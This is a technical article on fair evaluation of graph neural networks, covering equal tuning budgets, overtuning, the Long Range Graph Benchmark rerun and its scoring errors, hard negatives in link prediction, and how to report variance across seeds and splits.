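$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{FFN}\Big(\mathrm{Dropout}\big(\sigma(\mathrm{BN}(\textstyle\sum_{u} c_{uv}\,h_u^{(l-1)}\,W^{(l)} + e_{uv}\,W_e^{(l)}))\big) + h_v^{(l-1)}\Big).$$

Here the sum includes the node itself, $e_{uv}$ is the feature vector of the edge between $u$ and $v$, BN is normalisation, and FFN is the feed-forward network. The residual connection in this version adds the old vector unchanged.

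The listed ranges give 8,640 combinations per model and dataset, and the researchers state that they did not search exhaustively. An enhanced classic GNN reached the top three on all 14 datasets and came first on eight. The table shows five of the datasets. PascalVOC-SP consists of images cut into patches, and CLUSTER consists of artificial graphs whose communities the model must find. The last column gives the best competing model, excluding models pretrained on other data.

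| Dataset (measure) | Plain GCN | GCN+ | Best enhanced GNN | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC (error, lower is better) | 0.367 | 0.076 | GIN+ 0.065 | 0.057 |
| CLUSTER (accuracy) | 68.5 | 77.1 | GatedGCN+ 79.1 | 80.0 |
| PascalVOC-SP (F1) | 20.8 | 33.6 | GatedGCN+ 42.6 | 45.6 |
| ogbg-ppa (accuracy) | 68.4 | 80.8 | GatedGCN+ 82.6 | 80.2 |
| ogbg-molhiv (ROC-AUC) | 76.1 | 80.1 | GatedGCN+ 80.4 | 80.4 |

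As in the earlier study, only the best of three models counts on each dataset. GatedGCN+ took six of the eight first places, and GCN+ took the other two, on the Peptides datasets. GCN+ is well behind the leaders on PascalVOC-SP. On ogbg-molhiv, the winning margin is 0.02 points with a standard deviation of 1.6, which is a tie.

The competitors' scores come from their own papers. Luo and colleagues report that they retrained the transformers in the same search space but printed the published scores because none of the retrained ones were better. If that is right, the choice favours the transformers, since each gets the better of its two scores. But the table omits the retrained scores, so readers cannot judge how thorough the retraining was. In the node classification study, 18 of 104 retuned transformer scores rose by at least a point, and it would be surprising if careful retuning of so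 many models on 14 datasets never helped. The follow-up is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than that study, although its classic GNNs clearly improved a great deal.

The GCN+ ablations are also easy to misread. On CLUSTER, removing only the residual connections cut accuracy from 77.1% to 16.5%. The plain GCN lacks most of the added parts and still scores 68.5%, so the 60-point drop is a poor measure of what residual connections add. Evidently, the depth and other settings that suit a network with residual connections do not suit one without them, and the network fails to train. An ablation without retuning can therefore greatly overstate what a component adds. This matters less on Roman-Empire, where the published GCN score independently confirms the low score.

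### When a tuned GCN is still a GCN

A GCN with these additions is arguably no longer the baseline that earlier papers beat. The GCN+ layer is almost a transformer layer with the attention step replaced by a sum over neighbours. Its feed-forward network comes from transformers, and its positional encodings give each node information about the wider graph that plain message passing may not compute.

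Researchers have not settled on names for such models. Gu and colleagues modified a GCN to transform the information from each distance (direct neighbours, neighbours of neighbours and so on) separately, keep the results side by side, and learn how to combine them. They gave the modified network a new name, IGNN, and compared it with 30 baselines, although their paper's title is about making classic GNNs strong baselines. The software library pyagc offers the tuned models from the first Luo study as a separate class, "TunedGNN". The same modification can therefore appear as a better-tuned GCN in one table and as a new method in another.

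The difference affects rankings even when every model gets the same number of trials. Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, tested four GNNs on ten GraphLand datasets, each in two implementations. One set of implementations comes from the 2023 study of heterophilous graphs and includes skip connections and extra two-layer networks. The other uses the code of Luo and colleagues, which can give a node's own vector separate weights. Platonov and colleagues added a model with transformer-style attention to that code because it had none. Each model got 100 trials per dataset. The table gives each model's average rank among all models that ran on every dataset, where lower is better.

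| GNN | 2023 implementation | Luo implementation |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| GAT | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Transformer-style attention over neighbours | 7.7 | 10.2 |

GCN is the worst of the four in one column and the best in the other. On hm-prices, a network of clothing products labeled with prices, one version of GAT explains 75.4% of the variation and the other explains 67.2%. Whether GAT beats GCN depends on the parts around the message-passing step.

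A fair baseline depends on what the paper claims. If a paper claims that global attention improves predictions, the baseline should have the same residual connections, normalisation, feed-forward network and encodings as the new model, but no global attention. If that baseline scores as high as the new model, attention adds no measurable benefit on that benchmark. If a paper claims instead that people should replace an existing model with the new one, any well-tuned existing model is a valid baseline. An unmodified GCN from 2016 is useful mainly for comparing the results with older tables.

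### Equal grids and unequal models

Equal treatment can mean identical settings, identical search ranges, the same number of trials or the same computing time. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *A pipeline for fair comparison of graph neural networks*, chose identical settings. They trained seven models on nine datasets with one training procedure, gave all models roughly the same number of layers and weights, and decided against an extensive search because it would take too much computation. With identical settings, no model can win because someone put more effort into tuning it.

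Using identical settings can skew a comparison, because the same value can suit one model and hurt another. *Rethinking the Setting of Semi-supervised Learning on Graphs* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports that GCNII, a deep variant of GCN, scores 85.5% on Cora with a dropout rate of 0.6 but 79.0% with 0.75. Plain GCN scores about 81.5%, so GCNII could rank below it if both used 0.75 and would rank well above it if both used 0.6.

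A common grid avoids this problem but raises another one for models with extra settings. Suppose 5% of a GCN's combinations score about as well as the best one. The chance that $n$ random trials include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n},$$

which is 40% for ten trials and 99.4% for 100. The size of the grid does not matter, only the share of good combinations. Now suppose a transformer has two more settings with three values each, and only one of the nine pairs of values works well. The share of good combinations falls to 0.56%, and 100 trials find one of them only 43% of the time. An equal number of trials therefore favours simple models if the extra settings are sensitive, and makes little difference if they are not.

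Trials also differ in computing time. On ZINC, Luo and colleagues needed 7 seconds per epoch for GCN+ and 21 for the transformer GraphGPS, so GCN+ gets three times as many trials in the same time. On COCO-SP, a large set of images cut into patches, *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) reports about 8 hours of training for message-passing networks, 20 for most graph transformers and 40 for the slowest.

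They reduced the number of runs with what they call a linear search. They started from a default configuration, varied one setting at a time, and then combined the best values. They ran each configuration once, and only the final one with four seeds. With the ranges in the first Luo study, this takes 21 configurations instead of 2,160. However, it can miss settings that only work together. For example, residual connections may make no difference in a two-layer network, but a nine-layer network may fail without them. A search that starts from two layers without residual connections could therefore reject both changes and never try the deep network that did best on Roman-Empire.

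A comparison with unequal budgets can still support a conclusion if the method with the larger budget loses. Platonov and colleagues gave each GNN 100 trials. They gave pretrained graph models, also called graph foundation models, ten trials to tune the learning rate, or none if the model needs no training on the new dataset. These models have a fixed architecture, so there is little else to tune. Six of the nine pretrained models lost to every tuned GNN, usually by a wide margin. The other three use networks pretrained on many synthetic datasets to predict labels on a new dataset in one pass. The best of these, GraphPFN, beat every GNN on all ten datasets after fine-tuning. On hm-categories, its accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 73.5% for the best GNN. Insufficient tuning of the GNNs cannot easily explain this result, because they had ten times as many trials. The six models that lost might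 have done better with a larger budget, so their results are less conclusive, but the gaps are so large that the order would hardly have changed. On hm-categories, none of the six exceeded 21%.

### Large searches and small validation sets

A search over thousands of configurations could also find one that just happens to suit the validation data. Cora has 500 validation papers, so a validation score of 82% has a standard error of 1.7 points. The top configurations in a large grid often differ by less than that.

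*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measures how often this does harm. It defines overtuning as the difference in true error between the final choice and the best configuration that led the search earlier. If the configurations that successively led a search have true errors of 20%, 17% and 18%, the overtuning is one percentage point, a third of the three points that tuning could have gained. If the last one had an error of 21%, the search would have ended with a worse configuration than it started with.

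A re-analysis of search records from seven earlier collections in general machine learning found that, among searches that improved on the starting configuration at some point, about 60% showed no overtuning and about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the first one. Overtuning was mainly a concern on small datasets. These records do not come from GNNs, but noise in the validation score causes overtuning there too.

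Overtuning in this sense lowers the tuned model's test score, because the search picks a worse configuration than it could have. It therefore does not explain the gains of the classic GNNs. If the search overtuned GCN on Cora, a better configuration would have scored above 85.1%.

Li and colleagues describe another problem, which is that tuning on a large validation set can raise the test score. Cora's usual split has 140 training labels but 500 validation labels, and choosing settings by validation accuracy passes some information from those validation labels to the model. When they tuned five GNNs with validation sets of different sizes, going from 100 to 500 validation labels raised test accuracy by one to three points, although the training labels stayed the same.

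To show how far this can go, they gave a GCN 500 additional settings, one for each validation paper. Each setting is a guess at the paper's topic, which the network trains on as if it were a label. For one paper at a time, they trained a network with each of the seven possible topics and kept the guess that gave the highest validation accuracy, which is usually the true topic. This follows the normal rules because it uses validation labels only to choose settings and never uses the test labels. The GCN reached 85.8% on Cora, higher than both the best published result at the time and the 85.1% that a retuned GCN later reached.

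The improvement is real, but it comes from the extra labels, not the network's design. A method with more settings can gain more from those labels. This may explain part of the retuned GCN's gains of 1.5 to 3.5 points on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. It would not favour GCN over the transformers, which had at least as many settings and the same validation labels. The effect should be much smaller on Amazon Computers, where training labels outnumber validation labels three to one, and it cannot plausibly account for the 17.6-point gain on Roman-Empire.

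Li and colleagues propose giving each method a single set of labelled nodes, which its users can split into training and validation parts as they see fit. After choosing the settings, they retrain the model on all the labelled nodes. A method that needs many validation labels to choose its settings then has fewer training labels during the search, and no method can gain an advantage by using extra validation labels for tuning.

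### Setting and reporting a budget

Recent papers that propose new methods have begun to tune their baselines, some more thoroughly than others. *Fully Inductive Node Representation Learning via Graph View Transformation* (2025) tuned about a dozen GNNs separately on each dataset, searching three widths, five depths and three learning rates. It used five runs per configuration and chose by average validation accuracy. Other researchers can repeat this search of 45 configurations per model and dataset, but the stated grid leaves out dropout, normalisation and residual connections, which mattered most in the first Luo study's ablations. For GraphBench's social networks, Stoll and colleagues took the baseline architectures from GNN+, which gives later researchers a better starting point than a GCN from 2016.

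A sound procedure combines the better features of these studies:

1. Before the first run, list the methods and include a version of the new model without its new component. Give every method the same ranges for the settings they share, including dropout, normalisation, residual connections and depth. For settings that only one method has, use the ranges from its own paper.
2. Fix the number of trials per method and dataset. A hundred is a reasonable target where training is cheap. Platonov and colleagues needed between about an hour and just over a week on one graphics card for 100 trials of one GNN on one dataset. If a method has several sensitive settings of its own, give it more trials, and do not cut the baselines' share to pay for them.
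3. Use the same search algorithm, stopping rule and validation data for all methods. On small datasets, average several runs per configuration, because a single validation score is too noisy to choose by.
4. Check whether a chosen value lies at the edge of its range. If it does, widen the range for every method and not only for the one that needed it.
5. If the validation set is large compared with the training set, retrain every chosen configuration on both sets together, and fix the number of epochs in advance, since no validation data remain to decide when to stop.
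6. Train the chosen configuration again with new seeds and report those scores. Retune after removing a component, too, at least for the components on which the paper's claim depends.
7. Publish the ranges, the number of trials actually run, the chosen settings for every method and the computing time. Mark every score that comes from another paper.

If computing time allows, researchers should also report the test score of the configuration with the best validation score after 10, 30 and 100 trials. A new model that leads after 10 trials and ties after 100 is easier to tune, which is useful but doesn't show that it is more accurate. The new method also has an advantage from the trials its developers ran while designing it, which are harder to count and can't be matched for the baselines. Running the final search on datasets not used in the design removes most of this advantage.

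## Make the inputs, the prediction head and the scoring code the same

Two models with equal tuning budgets can still score differently for reasons unrelated to message passing or attention. One may receive rescaled features, have a larger prediction head (the small network that turns the final vectors into predictions), or be scored by a slightly different rule. All three problems occurred in a benchmark meant to test whether models can use information from distant nodes.

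### The Long Range Graph Benchmark

A message-passing network with six layers moves information at most six edges. Adding layers extends its reach, but the number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially, and the network has to compress all their information into one fixed-length vector. Global attention avoids this bottleneck, but the advantage is hard to see on molecules of 25 atoms. *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues, 2022) therefore assembled five datasets with larger graphs or with tasks that involve distant nodes.

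| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Average diameter | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func | 15,535 | 151 | 57 | functions of a peptide, such as antiviral |
| Peptides-struct | 15,535 | 151 | 57 | 3D properties of a peptide, such as length |
| PascalVOC-SP | 11,355 | 479 | 28 | object class of each patch of an image |
| COCO-SP | 123,286 | 477 | 27 | object class of each patch of an image |
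| PCQM-Contact | 529,434 | 30 | 10 | pairs of distant atoms that touch in 3D |

Peptides are short chains of amino acids. A graph's diameter is the number of edges between its two farthest nodes. The benchmark's creators trained four message-passing networks and two transformers, a plain one and a variant called SAN, each with about 500,000 parameters. On Peptides-struct, the mean absolute error was 0.3496 for GCN and 0.2529 for the plain transformer. They concluded that transformers significantly outperform message passing on these tasks.

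In the tables of Long Range Graph Benchmark, the plain transformer did not always beat the message-passing networks. On COCO-SP, GatedGCN scored 26.4 and the plain transformer 26.2, and on PCQM-Contact the plain transformer scored below GCN. Later papers on graph transformers still often copied the message-passing scores as baselines.

### A second layer in the prediction head

In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) reran GCN, GINE and GatedGCN, along with GPS, a transformer that combines global attention with a message-passing layer. They kept the limit of 500,000 parameters and tuned dropout, depth, learning rate, positional encoding and the depth of the prediction head one at a time, which takes only about 12 configurations per message-passing network and 14 for GPS.

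The table gives the published score and the new one. Lower is better on Peptides-struct, and higher is better elsewhere.

| Model | Peptides-func | Peptides-struct | PascalVOC-SP | COCO-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.30 → 68.60 | 0.3496 → 0.2460 | 12.68 → 20.78 | 8.41 → 13.38 |
| GINE | 54.98 → 66.21 | 0.3547 → 0.2473 | 12.65 → 27.18 | 13.39 → 21.25 |
| GatedGCN | 60.69 → 67.65 | 0.3357 → 0.2477 | 28.73 → 38.80 | 26.41 → 29.22 |
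| GPS | 65.35 → 65.34 | 0.2500 → 0.2509 | 37.48 → 44.40 | 34.12 → 38.84 |

On both peptide datasets, all three message-passing networks now beat GPS, whose scores hardly changed. On Peptides-struct, the plain GCN matched the best transformers published by then.

To find the cause, Tönshoff and colleagues changed only the head in the original configurations, from one linear layer to two layers with a non-linear function between them. This closed almost the whole gap on Peptides-struct and a considerable part of it on Peptides-func. GPS scored about the same with either head.

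A small example shows why the head can matter this much. Suppose a network averages a molecule's node vectors into two numbers, the share $a$ of atoms in rings and the share $b$ of carbon atoms, and the task is to predict the product $ab$. For molecules with $(a, b)$ equal to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the right answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1. A linear head computes $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, so its first and last predictions always have the same sum as its middle two. The first and last right answers sum to 1 and the middle two sum to 0, so no choice of weights gives all four. With a second layer, the head can compute ReLU$(a + b - 1)$, which does.

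A transformer can do this calculation before it reaches the head. Attention gives each node information about the whole graph, which the feed-forward network that follows can combine non-linearly. The linear head therefore put only the message-passing networks at a disadvantage, although the benchmark's creators had used it for both. The original training scores are consistent with this explanation. GCN's error on the training peptides was 0.2939, higher than the transformer's error on the test peptides, so GCN was underfitting rather than failing to generalise.

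In their rerun, Tönshoff and colleagues also used a different optimiser schedule, larger batches and another activation function. They also repaired GCN's skip connections, which in the original code did not bypass the final non-linearity of each layer. These changes contribute to the scores in the table, but not to the prediction-head experiment, which otherwise kept the old configuration.

### Unscaled image features

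Each image patch in PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP has 14 features, 12 colour statistics and the two coordinates of its centre, which differ in size by orders of magnitude. The usual remedy in computer vision is to subtract each feature's mean $\mu_i$ over the training data and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$\tilde x_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Suppose brightness has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and horizontal position has mean 250 and standard deviation 125. A very bright patch near the middle has raw features (0.9, 300), so position dominates. After normalisation the features are (2, 0.4), and brightness, the more unusual value, is larger.

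Of the earlier papers on the benchmark, only the one on CRaWl, a model based on random walks, normalised the features. CRaWl scored 45.88 on PascalVOC-SP, against GPS's published 37.48. With normalised features and tuning, GPS reached 44.40, so most of CRaWl's lead came from preprocessing and tuning rather than the random walks.

Tönshoff and colleagues also trained the original configurations with normalisation as the only change. This change accounted for at least half of the total gain for GCN, GINE and GPS. GatedGCN gained little, but its results varied much less between seeds.

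The transformer, GPS, kept its lead on the image datasets. It beat GatedGCN by 5.6 points on PascalVOC-SP and by 9.6 points on COCO-SP, where it had led by 7.7 points before the rerun. The chosen GPS models contain GatedGCN layers, so this is fairly direct evidence that attention helps on these datasets. However, GPS also has feed-forward networks, and a GatedGCN with feed-forward networks later came within three points of the best competitor on PascalVOC-SP.

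### One set of predictions, three scores

In PCQM-Contact, two atoms are in contact if they are more than five bonds apart in the molecule but within 3.5 ångströms (0.35 nanometres) of each other in space. For a true contact between atoms $h$ and $t$, the scoring code sorts the possible partners of $h$ by the model's score and finds the rank of $t$. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages the inverse of this rank over all $N$ true contacts:

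$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i}.$$

If $h$ has several true partners, they cannot all rank first. Raw MRR leaves them all in the list. Filtered MRR removes the other true partners before ranking $t$, so it does not penalize a model for placing another correct answer above $t$.

Suppose the list for $h$ contains five atoms from a molecule, including $h$ itself, and the model ranks them in the order $h$, $t_1$, $x$, $t_2$, $y$. The true partners are $t_1$ and $t_2$.

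| Rule | Rank of $t_1$ | Rank of $t_2$ | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 4 | (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 0.375 |
| Filtered | 2 | 3 | (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 0.417 |
| Filtered, and $h$ removed | 1 | 2 | (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75 |

An atom cannot be its own contact, so a self-loop, which pairs $h$ with itself, is always wrong. But self-loops tend to rank first because the benchmark's models score a pair by the dot product of the two atoms' vectors. The dot product of (1, 2) with itself is 5, and no other vector of the same length has a higher dot product with (1, 2).

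The benchmark's creators defined the score as the filtered MRR, with "each other node" as a possible partner, but their code computed the raw MRR and kept the self-loops. Tönshoff and colleagues scored one set of predictions in three ways, as raw MRR, filtered MRR, and filtered MRR without self-loops, and reported the results in percent.

| Model | Raw | Filtered | Filtered, no self-loops |
|---|---|---|---|
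| GCN | 34.24 | 36.31 | 45.26 |
| GINE | 35.09 | 37.25 | 46.17 |
| GatedGCN | 34.95 | 37.14 | 46.70 |
| GPS | 34.98 | 37.22 | 47.03 |

Filtering added 2.1 to 2.2 points, though the paper's text gives this as about three, and removing self-loops added another nine to ten. GINE ranks first without filtering and with filtering alone, but third once self-loops are also removed, when GPS leads. GPS's lead over GatedGCN is 0.33 points, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.04 over four seeds, so it is probably real but small.

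Scores also differ far more between rules than between models. If researchers scored a new model by the third rule and copied GCN's raw score from an older table, the new model would seem 11 points better even if it made the same predictions as GCN. Tuning had raised the raw scores of the message-passing networks by only two to three points. The safest remedy is to test one scoring program on a list short enough to check by hand, then run every model's saved predictions through it.

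### Are the tasks long-range?

If a GCN with six layers matches the transformers on graphs with a diameter of 57, the task may not need distant information at all. The GCN's result alone doesn't settle this, because its positional encodings carry some information about the whole graph. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure how far a trained model looks. The range of the model at node $u$ is

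$$\hat\rho_u = \frac{\sum_v \left|\partial F_u / \partial x_v\right| d(u,v)}{\sum_v \left|\partial F_u / \partial x_v\right|}.$$

$F_u$ is the model's output at $u$, $x_v$ is the input at node $v$, and $d(u,v)$ is the number of edges between $u$ and $v$. The derivative measures how strongly the output at $u$ responds to a small change in the input at $v$, so the range is an average distance weighted by the strength of this response. If the output responds to the node itself with strength 0.6, to a neighbour with 0.3 and to a node ten edges away with 0.1, the range is 0.6 · 0 + 0.3 · 1 + 0.1 · 10 = 1.3.

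Bamberger and colleagues first checked the measure on artificial tasks with a known range, where the measured range of well-trained networks approached the true value. Models solve the real tasks imperfectly, so one model's range can't be taken as the task's range. The researchers therefore compared six models on each dataset, using the settings from the 2023 rerun, to see whether the better models had longer ranges.

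On PascalVOC-SP, the message-passing networks had ranges of two to three edges and the two transformers had ranges of about ten, and models with longer ranges tended to score higher. On both peptide datasets, the message-passing networks had a range of about one edge, while GPS reached 19 on Peptides-func and still did worse. As a control, a transformer trained on Cora learned a range about as short as a GCN's, so attention does not force a model to use distant nodes.

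Bamberger and colleagues measured the range on the peptide tasks only before the step that merges the node vectors into one. They found that atoms need little information from distant atoms before that step. The merged vector still covers the whole molecule, and the two-layer head combines its parts, so the peptide tasks may depend on the whole graph without depending on interactions between particular distant atoms.

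Adamczyk, Ludynia and Czech (2025), in *Molecular Fingerprints Are Strong Models for Peptide Function Prediction*, found the same without a neural network. They counted how often each small fragment, reaching at most two bonds from an atom, occurs in a peptide, and gave the counts to decision trees. This scored 74.60 on Peptides-func, ahead of 73.11 for the best graph model in their comparison. On Peptides-struct it scored 0.2432 against 0.2447, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Training took 19 seconds on an ordinary processor for Peptides-func, while SAN can take up to 60 hours on a graphics card.

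Fragment counts mattered a lot. When the trees were given only whether each fragment was present, the error on Peptides-struct rose to 0.3049, and adding the peptide's length reduced it only to 0.2652. Adamczyk and colleagues conclude that the peptide datasets do not require modelling of long-range interactions. A better long-range model could still overturn that conclusion, but anyone who claims a gain from long-range modelling on these two datasets should first beat the trees trained on fragment counts.

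PascalVOC-SP is the best candidate for a long-range task among the datasets tested, but there is some doubt. GPS has a range of 9.2 there, close to the average distance of 10.7 between two nodes, and attention that only averaged over the image would also give a range close to that distance. The correlation is modest evidence because it covers only six models. Bamberger and colleagues did not test COCO-SP or PCQM-Contact.

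Another option is to build tasks whose range is known. In *LRIM*, Mathys, Christiansen and colleagues did this with a physical model of interacting magnets on a grid, in which one parameter sets how far the interactions reach. *NearFormer* (2026), which proposes a form of sparse attention, reports results on this benchmark and the five older datasets. Some researchers have also changed how they use the older datasets. *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026) takes its baselines from the 2023 rerun and reports an error of 0.2454 on Peptides-struct against GCN's 0.2460, which it describes as matching. The same result would have looked like a 30% improvement over the original GCN score.

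### Link prediction under one set-up

Scoring rules and training details vary even more in link prediction. Li, Shomer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, found that some papers on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed held out 10% of the edges for testing and others 20%. Some reported ROC-AUC and others ranking scores such as MRR or Hits@K. Hits@K is the share of true edges that a model ranks in the top K against false edges, called negatives. The team reran 19 methods on these three networks and four larger ones from the Open Graph Benchmark, with one split and one search grid per dataset.

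The simple baselines scored higher. GCN's Hits@50 on ogbl-collab rose from 47.1 to 55.0, and its Hits@100 on the protein network ogbl-ppa rose from 18.7 to 29.6. The graph autoencoder (GAE), which scores a pair of nodes by the dot product of their GCN vectors, improved its ROC-AUC on CiteSeer from 89.5 to 97.1.

Other gains came from giving methods the same inputs, not from tuning. Neo-GNN, which uses information about shared neighbours, rose from 57.5 to 66.1 on ogbl-collab and took first place once its graph included the validation edges at test time, as everyone else's already did. On the citation network ogbl-citation2, the MRR of simple formulas based on shared neighbours rose from about 50 to about 75 when citations were treated as two-way links. Earlier papers had done this for the GNNs but used one-way links for the formulas.

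On ogbl-ddi, a dense network of drug interactions, most GNN-based methods scored below their published Hits@20. BUDDY, NCN, NCNC and PEG all supplement a GNN with information about the pair of nodes, such as their common neighbours.

| Method | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| BUDDY | 78.51 | 29.60 ± 4.75 |
| NCNC | 84.11 | 70.23 ± 12.11 |
| PEG | 43.80 | 30.28 ± 4.92 |
| NCN | 82.32 | 76.52 ± 10.47 |
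| GraphSAGE | 53.90 | 49.84 ± 15.56 |
| GCN | 37.07 | 49.90 ± 7.23 |

BUDDY's developers trained it with six negatives for every true edge, but Li and colleagues used one for all methods. Li and colleagues also left out a pretraining step that NCNC's developers had used. The drops for BUDDY and NCNC are therefore little evidence of whether the original results would replicate with the original training recipes. The drops for NCN and GraphSAGE are smaller than the standard deviations. Validation scores on ogbl-ddi are also a poor guide to test scores. For NCN, settings with a validation score of 70 had test scores anywhere from 3 to 80, so choosing settings on validation data is close to choosing at random.

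Using a single negative sample for every method may handicap one that needs more, as any identical setting may, so it would be fairer to let each method tune the number.

The rerun probably still underrated the simple models on the large networks. Li and colleagues searched up to 324 configurations on Cora, but on ogbl-ppa they searched only six, varying just the learning rate and dropout. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, tuned GAE further and in some cases gave each node a learned vector as additional input. On ogbl-ppa, their GAE reached a Hits@100 of 78.4, compared with 62.6 for NCN, the best method in the 2023 rerun. Similar changes improved NCN, so the result does not show that GAE is the better design.

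### Which pairs count as negatives

A link predictor's score depends on the false edges used to test it. The standard procedure draws pairs of nodes at random and uses the same pairs for every true edge. In a large network, two random nodes almost never share a neighbour, so most of these pairs are easy to reject.

Li and colleagues replaced randomly chosen false pairs with harder ones, using a procedure called HeaRT. For a true edge between $a$ and $b$, HeaRT picks 500 false pairs, half containing $a$ and half containing $b$. The other node in each pair looks plausible by simple measures, such as shared neighbours or similar features. This resembles recommending friends to one user. On ogbl-citation2, the best MRR fell from almost 90 to just over 20.

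The ranking changed as well. The table gives the MRR on Cora and each method's place among the 19.

| Method | Random negatives | Place | HeaRT negatives | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 37.83 ± 7.75 | 1 | 14.74 ± 0.69 | 5 |
| NBFNet | 37.69 ± 3.97 | 2 | 13.56 ± 0.58 | 11 |
| Node2Vec | 37.29 ± 8.82 | 3 | 14.47 ± 0.60 | 7 |
| GCN | 32.50 ± 6.87 | 5 | 16.61 ± 0.30 | 2 |
| GAE | 29.98 ± 3.21 | 10 | 18.32 ± 0.41 | 1 |
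| PEG | 22.76 ± 1.84 | 15 | 15.73 ± 0.39 | 3 |

The standard deviations show that much of the old ranking on Cora was noise, so some of these changes in rank would have happened with any new test. Across the seven datasets, methods without special information about the node pair took ten top-three places under HeaRT, compared with five before. That suggests that easy negatives had made the more complex designs look better than they were.

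HeaRT introduces its own bias by selecting false pairs that score high on shared neighbours, among other measures. A method that relies on shared neighbours will therefore do worse partly because of how the pairs were chosen. Some of the pairs treated as false may also be true links that nobody has recorded yet.

In *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced a second problem with random negatives to the number of edges per node. If researchers draw true edges at random, a node with ten edges is ten times as likely to appear as a node with one, but random pairs don't favour nodes with more edges. A formula that multiplies the two nodes' numbers of edges, using no other information about the graph, therefore reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.83 on 90 networks and placed 13th of 26 methods.

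When Aiyappa and colleagues drew the false pairs with the same preference for well-connected nodes, the formula's score fell to 0.54, which put it last. GCN rose from 14th to second, and GIN fell from ninth to 20th. The correction deliberately makes a node's number of edges useless for prediction, although in some applications that number is a legitimate clue. They defend the correction mainly with a separate test in which each method recommended 50 partners for every node. The ranking from that test agreed better with the corrected benchmark than with the usual one.

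Some newer papers report such harder tests. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) uses negatives matched by the number of links. *TGSBM* (2026), which proposes a graph transformer, includes results under HeaRT. It describes its method as leading on Cora with 16.98, but the same passage gives GAE 18.32, so the lead apparently holds only among the transformers.

The choice of negative pairs should depend on how the model will be used. For a recommender, they should share a node with the true edge, as in HeaRT, while random pairs are more suitable for a system that screens a whole network for missing links. Researchers who are unsure can score the same trained models against both sets, which takes far less computation than training them again.

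## Tell differences from noise, and rank methods across datasets

Two methods rarely get the same score, even with the same data, tuning budget and scoring code. If someone repeated the experiment, some of the differences would recur, and others would shrink or change sign. Which ones recur depends on whether the repetition changes the seed, the split or the dataset.

### What a ± covers

Let $\sigma_{seed}$ and $\sigma_{split}$ be the standard deviations of a model's score when only the seed or only the split changes. To estimate how a model does on a typical split, a researcher can train it $k$ times on one split, or once on each of $k$ splits. The standard errors of the two averages are, respectively,

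$$\sqrt{\sigma_{split}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{seed}^2}{k}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{split}^2 + \sigma_{seed}^2}{k}}.$$

For GCN on PubMed, the results of Shchur and colleagues imply that accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across seeds and 2.9 across splits. The mean of a hundred runs on one split therefore has a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with about 0.9 for ten runs, each on a different split. The true error for the ten runs is somewhat larger because all the splits come from one graph.

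Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared sources of variance on five tasks without graphs, including image classification and predicting which peptides bind to an immune protein. They varied one source at a time while keeping the others fixed, with 200 repetitions for most sources. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. New initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as new weights. They recommend varying as many sources as possible at once, because averaging repeated runs cannot remove the effect of a source that stays fixed.

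The meaning of a ± sometimes changes within one table. For example, *GRAPHNETZ* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026), which presents a software package that trains GNNs with several seeds and runs statistical tests on the results by default, reports 81.1 ± 0.1 for a GCN on Cora and 70.5 ± 5.9 on MUTAG. Each ± is a 95% confidence interval for the mean of ten runs. On Cora all ten runs used the usual split, so the interval reflects only variation from the seed. On MUTAG each run drew its own split and scored the model on about 38 molecules, so the interval reflects variation from both the seed and the split.

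*Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026), which proposes an attention model named PRAT, reports ± as the standard deviation over ten fixed splits with a single seed. An appendix repeats the evaluation with three seeds to separate variation due to splits from variation due to seeds. The paper states explicitly what its ± measures, which few papers do.

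An interval computed only over random seeds can be misleadingly narrow. On one split of Minesweeper, *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* reports that a transformer beat fixed features by 0.44 points, with an interval over seeds of 0.40 to 0.47. Over ten splits, the lead ranged from 0.28 to 0.67.

None of these intervals accounts for variation between datasets. Showing that a method is better on graphs in general requires a test that treats each dataset as one observation.

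### Two models on one dataset

Suppose GAT and GCN each run with five seeds, and GAT leads by 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 points. The paired t-test divides the mean difference $\bar d$ by its standard error. Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ their number:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.8}{0.224/\sqrt{5}} = 8.0.$$

If the two models were equally good and the differences followed a bell curve, a value at least this far from zero would occur with probability 0.0013. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a difference is called significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

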